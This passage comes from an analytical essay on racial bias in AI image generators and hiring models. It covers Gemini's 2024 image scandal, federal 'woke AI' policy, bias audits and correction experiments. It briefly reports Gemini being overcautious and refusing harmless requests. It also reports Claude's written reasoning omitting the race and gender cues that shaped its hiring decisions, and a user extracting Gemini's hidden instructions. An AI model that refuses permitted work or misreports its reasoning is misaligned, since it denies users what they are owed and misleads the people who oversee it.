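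This inference is reasonable, but the documents do not establish it, because a company sincerely committed to anti-racism could have written the same 16 pages. The term "protected classes" even suggests a different motive. It comes from American anti-discrimination law, which generally does not cover economic class either, so OpenAI's lawyers may have shaped the list as much as its publicists did.

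### Gemini in February 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing plainly inaccurate historical images. Requests for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 returned almost no white people, as Phan recounts in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. One user who asked for the King of England got a middle-aged white man, a drawing of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. Gemini also seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*.

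The most likely cause of Gemini's historically inaccurate images was hidden prompt rewriting, the method OpenAI had used for DALL·E 2. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to users' requests. Part of the evidence was a user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe its instructions, but chatbots' descriptions of themselves are unreliable.

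Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities in Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Google might have been adding terms to prompts at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have left the prompt unchanged and been favouring pictures of people with darker skin when it chose which results to display.

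Google admitted on 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark", and the next day it stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. On 23 February one of its senior vice presidents published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not describe the hidden instructions, so his account fits either of Mitchell's possibilities.

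The following Monday, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% to close at $138.75. The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"* put that day's loss at about $70 billion. By the time Fox Business published *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, the shares had fallen 5.4% since the pause, a loss of $96.9 billion, while the Nasdaq had fallen 0.6%. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall leaves about $86 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the backlash in the example above. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the images were "completely unacceptable".

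These numbers are a poor measure of what the diversity edits cost Google. A fall in market value is a loss on paper for shareholders, and it may not last. Investors may also have been worried about something other than race. A year earlier, Alphabet had lost about as much after Bard made a factual mistake in its first advertisement, as Bove (2023) reported in *A robot's $100 billion error*. Both times, a new Google product had failed in public while the company was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The share price is good evidence that public failure is expensive, but it can't show whether a failed attempt at diversity costs more than any other failure.

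Google expected to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people within weeks but took six months. In late August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that the feature would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users and only in English. The company said it had made technical improvements and tested the product more thoroughly. It did not say whether Gemini would still vary the people it depicted in response to open-ended requests.

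The length of the pause suggests that too much diversity wasn't Google's only problem, since it could have fixed that quickly by deleting the instruction. But Gemini would then probably have drawn mostly white people, and Google would have faced the older complaint. With a scandal likely either way, it was in Google's interest to offer no pictures of people until it had something better.

The size of a backlash also depends on who makes the mistake. Ars Technica's reporter thought OpenAI's awkward pictures of 2022 attracted less attention because the company was relatively small. Baum and Villasenor note that critics also found racially diverse founding fathers in Meta's image generator, but this did not cause an uproar on the scale of Gemini's.

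Zajko concludes that companies now have to weigh the reputational risk of acting against the white default, because the outcry over Google's attempt at diversity was more severe than any criticism of OpenAI for drawing a world of white men. He suspects that OpenAI preferred to leave that default in place, but he does not claim to know whether it was trying to avoid a similar outcry. Any retreat was temporary, since the generator OpenAI launched in 2025 drew a more varied mix than DALL·E 3, according to the company's own figures.

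### Competing readings of the images

In its explanation, Google treats the pictures as an overcorrection, a sensible adjustment that went too far. Offert and Phan call them an undercorrection, because the pictures erase past injustices. They write that nobody would need to alter a prompt in the world such pictures show. The legal scholars Tonja Jacobi and Matthew Sag make a similar point about what they call the "Black Nazi Problem". In Zajko's summary, the pictures turn a movement founded on racial purity into a multiracial project.

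The term "undercorrection" covers a harm that "overcorrection" misses. A picture of a racially mixed German army in 1943 is inaccurate, and it also conceals who the regime was persecuting. *Synthetic History*, a 2025 study that tests how image models depict the past, likewise treats historical representation as a matter of cultural memory and collective identity as well as factual accuracy. But the term is slightly misleading, since more of the same correction would have made the pictures worse.

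Many conservatives attributed the pictures to ideology. Some users claimed that Google was deliberately discriminating against white people and rewriting history, and Elon Musk posted a cartoon that put "Woke Racist" beside the logos of Gemini and OpenAI. Phan argues that these critics mistook a brittle technical fix for a conspiracy because the pictures confirmed a fear that white people were being replaced.

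The conservative reading is partly correct, since Google chose to vary the race of people in its generated images, and that choice reflects a view about how people should appear. The historical pictures are much harder to explain as ideology, because no anti-racist programme calls for depicting Nazis as Black. The refusals to draw white people are more serious. They were probably accidental too, but anyone who judges institutions by their results, as Macpherson's definition of institutional racism requires, cannot excuse unequal treatment on the grounds that it was unintended.

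*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has since measured how much diversity edits reduce accuracy. The researchers collected 756 cases, 600 about race and the rest about gender. Each case covered a group, such as the Founding Fathers, that took part in a real historical event. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the participants, with and without a request for diversity, and used software to sort the faces into seven racial groups. They could not test Gemini because Google had already switched off its pictures of people.

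One of their measures is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everybody at an event was white and the picture shows white and Black people, it is correct for six of the seven groups, or 86%. Another measure is the number of groups that are in the picture but not in the historical record. The table shows the results for DALL·E 3, with the second measure converted into groups per picture.

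| Request to DALL·E 3 | Groups right | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can take part "irrespective of" race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with historical facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Asking for diversity lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points; for Stable Diffusion, the drop was between three and five. For the rows "with historical facts", a language model looked up the event on Wikipedia, identified the participants and added this information to the request. Accuracy then rose above its original level, even with the instruction for diversity still in the request.

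DALL·E 3 was not very accurate to begin with. Some of the extra groups in the first row may come from OpenAI's own prompt rewriting, and others from software that misread the generated faces. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, produced the historical answers from Wikipedia, and two people who checked a sample judged about 93% correct. The same errors affect every row, so the rows can still be compared.

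The results support Google's explanation over the conspiracy theory, because a general request for diversity is enough to cause such mistakes without anyone intending them. They also show that a company can avoid many of these mistakes, but every request then needs a search and an extra language model step. These additions take time, and OpenAI had already rejected a better rewriting system for DALL·E 3 partly because it was too slow. Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer that Gemini's problem was "solvable" but would take a lot of work, and that the people at Google probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. A company that wants a quick, cheap fix may therefore cause the backlash that later leads it to withdraw the fix.

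### Federal contracts and "woke AI"

The ideological reading became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and he counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of it. His main example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. He does not name Gemini, but the description fits Gemini better than any other case.

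The order restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and the first requirement includes giving priority to historical accuracy. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not prohibit debiasing, and Trump writes that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI works in the private marketplace.

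That exception could matter a lot for prompt rewriting. A company would struggle to defend the words OpenAI secretly added to DALL·E 2 prompts, but it could argue that DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts were visible to any user who looked. The order's main requirements also cover only language models, although the scandal Trump uses to justify them came from an image generator.

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask sellers for a policy on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the two principles. For riskier uses, they may also ask for the hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the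 contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They have to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable".

Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted that the memo reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than like the order. The word "woke" appears in the memo only in the order's title.

One department's rules show how much the policy had changed by the time officials wrote it into contracts. On 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting officers a letter with the same title as the memo, telling them to add a clause to contracts for AI services. Contractors must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and must correct any serious bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department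 can withhold payment. Officials must also assess a system's implications for civil rights before buying it. The clause does not cover the contracts under which private organisations run the department's national laboratories.

An order against diversity programmes has led at least one department to require tests for demographic bias. In principle, those tests could detect both a chatbot that treats Black users worse and one that refuses to draw white people. How well they work will depend on which tests the department approves.

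All three documents still apply by their own terms. The order has no end date, the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and the department's letter stays in effect until someone replaces or cancels it.

For a company that sells to the government, contract terms can raise the expected cost of both making a bias fix and not making one. If a diversity edit creates a 2% chance of losing a $150 million contract, its expected cost rises by $3 million. Under a clause like the Energy Department's, leaving a demographic bias uncorrected can also put payment at risk.

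It is unclear whether any company has changed a product in response to the order. Image generators still produced mostly images of white people in early 2026, but DALL·E 3 did the same in August 2024, almost a year before the order, so the dates alone don't show that the order had an effect. A company's own statement, a contract dispute, or tests of the same product shortly before and after a change would be better evidence.

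### The companies named in Gender Shades

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The audit named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The retest also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%.

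This is the best evidence that exposure makes companies act. The named companies became more accurate on the group where they had performed worst, while two competitors that hadn't been named, Amazon and Kairos, still had large gaps. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, though, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they might also have improved from an even worse start. Both tests also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on them.

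If exposure caused the changes, Raji and Buolamwini's results support Offert and Phan's claim about motive but weaken the criticism it implies. The companies acted only after somebody embarrassed them, but they changed the software itself rather than adjusting its results for show.

They also had little reason to fear a backlash, because almost nobody objects when software makes fewer mistakes, and accuracy helps to sell it. A prompt like "a person walking a dog" has no correct answer, so any mix of people an image generator depicts will displease somebody. A self-interested company is therefore likely to correct measurable errors more readily than contested depictions, and the contrast between Gender Shades and Gemini fits that prediction.

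### Product quality, law and conviction

Companies have reasons to debias their models even without a scandal. Raghavan wrote that Google's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Casey Newton of Platformer similarly argued that a chatbot often lacks information about who is using it or whom they expect to see, so showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one picture will suit the user.

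The desire to satisfy users is also commercial, but unlike fear of scandal, it gives a company reason to improve a product that no journalist has criticised. But it supports variety only while the company knows little about its users. Newton expected chatbots to learn people's preferences and show them more of what they already wanted to see. For some users that would mean a return to all-white pictures, and a company concerned only with satisfaction would have no reason to object.

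Legal liability gives companies a stronger motive to fix bias when a model influences housing, jobs or credit, where anti-discrimination law applies, than when it draws imaginary people. Liability could lead a company to correct faults that customers can't see, provided somebody is likely to detect them and sue.

Staff conviction is the hardest motive to observe. While Google was under attack for the historical pictures, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that the company took "representation and bias seriously" and would keep showing a range of people in response to open-ended prompts (Fortune, 2024). Defending the policy that week was not the easiest course, so his statement is some evidence of sincerity, though he also cited Google's global user base as a reason.

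Employees with strong convictions do not always prevail when those convictions conflict with a product. Zajko cites Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Google says she resigned, which she disputes. The company later fired Mitchell, the researcher who went on to explain what might have gone wrong with Gemini. Scholars have interpreted Gebru's departure as an example of what happens when concern about inequality conflicts with profit. This is one contested case, but it suggests that such employees influence a company mainly when their goals match its interests.

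OpenAI's study of user names is a partial counterexample to the idea that companies respond only to visible faults, because the researchers looked for stereotypes that a single user could hardly have noticed. But the results were flattering to OpenAI, and a company can choose which of its studies to publish.

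## Whether corrected outputs reduce harm to people

A correction helps people only if it changes something outside the software. Generated pictures can change what viewers believe about a group, and a model's advice can change who gets a job or medical help. Most experiments have used uncorrected outputs, so researchers know more about the harm outputs cause than about how much of it a correction removes.

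### What viewers learn from generated pictures

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran an experiment with 100 participants. In each round, participants picked the likeliest financial manager from photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black). They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, three at a time for a second and a half. When participants repeated the first task, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, and Black men 5.6% of the time, down from 6.6%. The share choosing white men barely changed in a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

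A brief look at skewed pictures can shift a racial judgement. But participants in Glickman and Sharot's study were guessing who holds a job, which differs from deciding who should get one, and they guessed again straight after seeing the pictures. The researchers didn't test a corrected set of pictures.

Some evidence suggests that such effects can last, although it concerns gender and ordinary search results. Stanford University (2024) describes a study in which Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues asked people to look up 22 occupations on either Google News or Google Images and then say which gender they associated with each. Searching for images strengthened gender bias, and three days later the people who had done so still showed stronger bias than those who had read text.

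### Experiments with corrected pictures

The most direct test of a correction is in AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki's *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL twelve times, once for each combination of six races and two genders. Their software picks one version at random for each picture, so the operator can set the overall mix. With equal shares as the target, the prompt "a photo of a person" produced all six races in nearly equal numbers.

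Participants then saw six pictures of a chef, a dietitian or a journalist. Some saw six white people from the original model, and others saw one person of each race from the corrected one. They then estimated what percentage of people in that profession in the United States are white. A separate group answered without seeing any pictures. In three similar experiments, participants answered questions about the share of men in certain professions, beards among Middle Eastern men and head coverings among Middle Eastern women.

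Compared with seeing no pictures, seeing the corrected pictures lowered participants' estimates in all four experiments. The uncorrected pictures raised estimates in three. In the fourth, all-white pictures had no significant effect on estimates of how white a profession is, perhaps because participants already expected mostly white faces. The correction on race therefore did more than undo the effect of the skewed pictures, which was not measurable.

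AlDahoul and colleagues describe a lower estimate as less biased, but it is more accurate only if people's original estimates were too high. A set of pictures with one white face in six could easily push someone below the true figure. Critics of quick fixes worry that varied pictures make a profession look more equal than it is, and the experiment shows that a corrected generator can move beliefs in that direction. It doesn't show that anyone became less interested in reform as a result. Participants also answered immediately after viewing the pictures, so the shift may have faded soon afterward.

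Experiments on gender give less reason to expect balanced pictures to help much. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, describes how 1,881 people used what looked like a new image generator, then took a test of whether they paired words such as "genius" more quickly with men than with women. A score of zero means no difference in speed. People who had seen only pictures of objects scored 0.20 in the first of the three studies and 0.14 in the third. Those who had seen equal numbers of men and women in each occupation scored 0.22 and 0.17, so the balanced pictures had no measurable effect.

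Reversing the stereotype worked better at first. When the generator showed every physicist as a woman and every nurse as a man, the score fell to 0.10 in the first study. In the second study it was 0.11, which was lower than among people who had used no generator (0.18) but not significantly lower than among those who had seen objects (0.15). The third study found no effect. Few participants wanted such a generator. When asked to choose a policy, 44% preferred pictures that match the real workforce, 32% preferred equal numbers of men and women, and 4% preferred more women than men where that would reduce inequality.

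Sim and colleagues retested some of the first group about ten weeks later, but they reported the results in an appendix and still call for longer studies. Their stereotypical pictures didn't increase bias, whereas Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers did. Sim and colleagues measured a quick mental association, which was already strong before anyone saw a picture, while the Stable Diffusion study measured a choice between faces.

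People selected stereotypical images more often when an image generator offered more of them, according to a summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which covers five experiments with 2,994 American adults. Making people aware of the stereotypes did not reduce their use of those they considered harmless. Correcting the generator's output would therefore reduce the use of such images where a warning label would not.

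Labelling pictures as AI-made may even make some viewers less critical of them. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) tested 495 participants' reactions to skewed pictures. Participants judged pictures of college students less biased when they believed AI had made them. With pictures of older people, the AI label increased moral outrage instead. These results concern judgements of the pictures, not changes in belief about the people in them. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, attributing the pictures to an artist instead of AI did not significantly change what viewers believed.

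### Attractive faces and real applicants

A generator could show equal numbers of white and Black people and still make one group look more attractive than the other, which corrections that count faces by race would not detect. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) measured the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 image generators. On both of their main automated measures, faces generated from prompts for white people scored higher than faces from prompts for Black people in every generator. Such measures may favour white faces, so the researchers also compared generated faces with photographs of real people of the same race. The increase in score from real to generated faces was larger for white people than for Black people, by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

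To test whether the faces affect hiring, the researchers then asked 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer service job. Depending on the group, some of the profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Every group also rated the same twelve test applicants, who had real photographs. People who saw the AI faces chose 72.5% of the test applicants for an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw only ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

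A drop of five points would matter to real applicants, but ordinary generated pictures would probably cause a smaller one, because Alvero and colleagues chose generated faces that averaged 5.75 on a seven-point scale of attractiveness, against 2.99 for the photographs. The experiment lasted one session and covered one job. The figure averages all the test applicants, so it is evidence that generated faces can harm real people's chances, but not that they harm Black applicants more. Nobody in the experiment saw pictures from a corrected generator.

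### Which applicants the models favour

A language model's answers affect people more directly when an employer uses them to screen résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models with fictional applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

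GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. It treated the other pairs the same, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

That is a little more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant under a stricter test that allows for the number of models.

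Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare models before and after post-training. GPT-5.4 mini, the most recent OpenAI model they tested, had no significant racial gap.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement can reverse it. Inclusive language led some downloadable models to favour applicants who weren't white, while coded language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, including a study of hiring emails that favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, though the result depended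 heavily on the prompt. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

The table adds the results of a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

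| Study | What the models saw | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Matched profiles, different names | Favoured white names by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, 13 newer models | The same | None, or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | Résumés with details of a real company | Favoured Black applicants by up to 12 points |
| *Linguistic Triggers* | Job advertisements with varied wording | Either direction, depending on the wording |
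| Vohra and Ravikiran | Applications with different names | None after correction for multiple tests |

These results rule out any general claim that language models favour white applicants, or that they favour Black applicants. They also make it risky to correct a screening model on the assumption that it favours white applicants. An employer who added a preference for Black applicants to offset that assumed bias could widen a gap that is already in their favour.

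### Correcting a screening model from the inside

The simplest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a reminder about the law to a detailed account of fair hiring. In a simple test with names and résumés, the racial gap almost vanished. Then they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, despite the instructions.

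The gap was hard to predict. It disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, and returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of applicants. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and Claude never mentioned either one in its written reasoning.

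They had more success changing the model's internal calculations, with a relative of the activation steering that other researchers used for dialect. From texts about white and Black people, they derived a direction **u** in the model's internal numbers that roughly tracks race. They also found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' averages along that direction. Whenever the model reads a résumé, the correction replaces its list of numbers **v** with

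**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

**v** · **u** measures how far the list lies in the racial direction. If the white average is 4 and the Black average is 2, the midpoint is 3. Résumés that measure 4.2 and 1.9 both move to 3, while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer.

Across four downloadable models, the correction brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers derived the correction from invented texts, but it also worked on real résumés that had no racially distinctive name and mentioned a historically Black college, a cue it had not been built for. This is good evidence against the claim that technical fixes are always shallow.

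The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so OpenAI could apply it to GPT-4o, but an employer who uses the model over the internet can't. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants and only two genders, and they generally left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include.

Gao and colleagues removed a bias that favoured Black applicants. They argue that bias in either direction violates the basic requirement of equal treatment, and by that standard the correction is an improvement. Whether it reduces racial disadvantage depends on what the employer does next.

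### People who follow biased advice

Many employers leave the final choice to a person, who could in principle overrule a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking 528 participants to choose between applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants picked applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't necessarily professional recruiters, who might rely on the system less because they trust their own judgement more, or rely on it more because they have less time.

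Glickman and Sharot found something similar in a task unrelated to race, in which participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI system disagreed with them, compared with 4% of the time in a separate test without advice. The system's bias also carried over to answers they gave before seeing its choice. Participants answered "sad" for 49.9% of the groups before working with a system that leaned towards that answer, and for 61.4% by the last round.

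The same mechanism can also spread corrections. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. An accurate system reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again on answers they gave before seeing its estimate. Participants noticed the accurate system's influence more than the biased one's, although both had equally large effects. A reviewer who feels independent may therefore be a weak safeguard against a biased model.

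Advice that contradicts a stereotype can also change people's judgements, but perhaps less durably. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, 782 participants chose character traits to describe strangers from their faces, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Stereotypical recommendations about men and women increased participants' own stereotyping. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated and even reversed it, but their influence spread less well than that of the stereotypical ones.

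### From interviews to job offers

Correcting the screening stage can achieve only part of what matters to applicants, because those selected for interview still need a job offer. Suppose an employer's model selects 30% of applicants from group A for interview and 24% from group B. Managers then make offers to 20% of the interviewed applicants from group A and 15% of those from group B. Multiplying the two rates gives an applicant's chance of an offer, which is 6% in group A and 3.6% in group B.

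| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30% × 20% = 6.0% | 24% × 15% = 3.6% | 2.4 points |
| Equal interview rates | 30% × 20% = 6.0% | 30% × 15% = 4.5% | 1.5 points |
| Equal offer rates after interview | 30% × 20% = 6.0% | 24% × 20% = 4.8% | 1.2 points |
| Both | 30% × 20% = 6.0% | 30% × 20% = 6.0% | 0 |

Correcting the model perfectly would remove 0.9 of the 2.4 points. The remaining 1.5 depend on the employer, and no change to the screening software will reduce them.

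Correcting the model also makes reform by the employer more valuable, so the two are complements here, at least in their direct effects. Equalising the managers' decisions removes 1.2 points if the model is still biased, but 1.5 points once the model is fair, because more people from group B then reach the stage where managers decide.

All this assumes that the later rates stay fixed when the model changes, but they might not. Managers may like the additional applicants from group B less. If they made offers to only 10% of them, group B's overall rate would rise to 4.2% instead of 4.5%. If the managers had a fixed idea of how many people from group B to hire, the rate might not rise at all. It could also rise above 4.5% if meeting more applicants from group B made the managers less prejudiced.

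By the same arithmetic, removing a bias that favours a disadvantaged group can widen the gap in job offers. Suppose the model interviews 32% of group B and 30% of group A, and the managers behave as before. Group B's chance of an offer is then 4.8%. Lowering its interview rate to 30% makes the model's treatment equal, but reduces that chance to 4.5% and widens the gap in offers from 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Somebody who cares most about equal treatment at each stage will still want the correction, while somebody more concerned with who ends up with a job has reason to correct the managers' decisions first.

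### Why a model can pass a general test and still discriminate

Developers often report how a model scores on a standard set of questions about stereotypes. *Dubious Debiasing* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues) argues that a good score gives little reason to think a general-purpose model is fair. A model that predicts loan repayment does a single task, so a tester can compare its errors for each group. People use a general-purpose model to rank applicants, draft emails, write code and tell bedtime stories, and fairness means something different in each case. The company that builds the product people use often didn't train the model, and often doesn't know how it was trained.

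Even for a single task, a test result may not hold for a different set of people. Demographic parity, one common standard, requires a model to accept the same share of each group. A screening model might reject everyone who has been out of work for more than a year. If 10% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants in the test data have such a gap, the model accepts 90% of each group and passes. In a city where a factory closure has cost more Black workers their jobs, the figures might be 25% and 10%. The same model would then accept 75% of Black applicants and 90% of white ones. Anthis and colleagues add that most researchers don't consider demographic parity enough to make a model fair.

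Hiding race from the model doesn't solve the problem either. Language is full of clues to people's backgrounds, and deleting them all would make many texts useless. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine downloadable models could detect demographic identity in résumés even after researchers had removed the identifying details. Karvonen and Marks found that a person's college can reveal their race. Dialect can reveal it too.

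Ryan Steed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They reduced the bias in a pre-trained language model, then trained it further for two tasks, identifying occupations from biographies and flagging toxic comments. The initial correction did little to reduce unequal results in the finished systems, which depended more on the data for each task. Their model was much smaller than today's chatbots, and many employers now write a prompt instead of training a model further. But Karvonen and Marks found the same weakness in newer models, where a few sentences about a company brought back a gap that had disappeared in the simple test.

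General tests can expose a bad model, but finding out whether a product treats applicants equally requires testing it with its actual instructions, the kinds of applicants it receives and the people who act on its advice.

### The health-risk algorithm

The strongest case for technical correction is the health algorithm that Mullainathan discussed in his defence of fixing software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, shows how much a well-chosen correction might achieve. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the highest scores automatically qualified patients for consideration for extra care. Black patients made up 17.7% of that group, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal scores. The researchers measured bias by how much sicker Black patients were than white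 patients with the same score. Working with the manufacturer, they reduced this gap by 84% by making the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone.

These figures come from recalculating scores with existing records. They show who would have qualified for consideration, but not how many people then received care or became healthier. Doctors still had to decide whom to enrol, so the two-stage problem also applies here.

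The correction worked so well partly because the algorithm had a single target, cost, that engineers could replace. The researchers could also detect its errors because they had medical records showing how sick each patient was. And because the score was used to select patients for extra care, a better score could change who got help without first changing viewers' beliefs.

It also predicted only one number from a patient's records, so it was not a generative model. A chatbot that answers "yes" or "no" to each résumé does a similarly narrow job, and an employer can test it in much the same way. But the employer usually lacks an equivalent of the medical records. Performance reviews exist only for people the company hired, and the managers who wrote them may share the bias the employer is trying to measure.

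## What institutional measures add, and how well they work

An employer that corrects a biased screening model can also undo the correction, and rejected applicants would probably never find out. Institutional measures address problems that correcting the model does not. Under a legal standard, the employer no longer decides how much bias is acceptable. Liability gives the employer or its software supplier a reason to look for unnoticed bias, and inspection rights let outsiders look for it too. A complaints procedure lets rejected applicants contest the decision. Compensation can reach people the old model rejected, which correcting the model cannot do.

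Institutional measures may exist only on paper, like the race equality policies that Ahmed studied. Laws and company programmes therefore need the same test as a fine-tuned image generator, which is whether the people affected fared differently than they would have without the measure.

### Diversity programmes inside companies

The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly applied this test to corporate diversity programmes in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They took the workforce figures that 708 American private-sector workplaces reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and surveyed which programmes each workplace had adopted and when. They could then compare the make-up of management before and after a programme began, allowing for changes at workplaces without one.

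Measures that made somebody responsible for results worked best. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of a manager being a Black woman rose by about 27%, and the odds for a Black man by about 12%. These are increases from a low base. If Black women held 2% of management jobs, a 27% rise in the odds would bring them to about 2.5%. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, while diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews had the least effect. Training worked better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible for results.

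Companies chose their own programmes, so those with committees may already have been more serious about diversity. The survey also relied on respondents knowing what their workplace had done years earlier. The pattern is still relevant to Mullainathan's comparison between biased people and biased software. Programmes that tried to change managers' minds worked less well than those that changed who was accountable for diversity figures.

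A later experiment also found little benefit from training. In *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2019), Edward Chang and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a global company to either a short course on bias, mainly against women, or an unrelated course. The bias training improved attitudes among groups that had been less supportive of women, but didn't change their behaviour at work. It did change some behaviour among groups that already strongly supported women.

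### Differences between large employers

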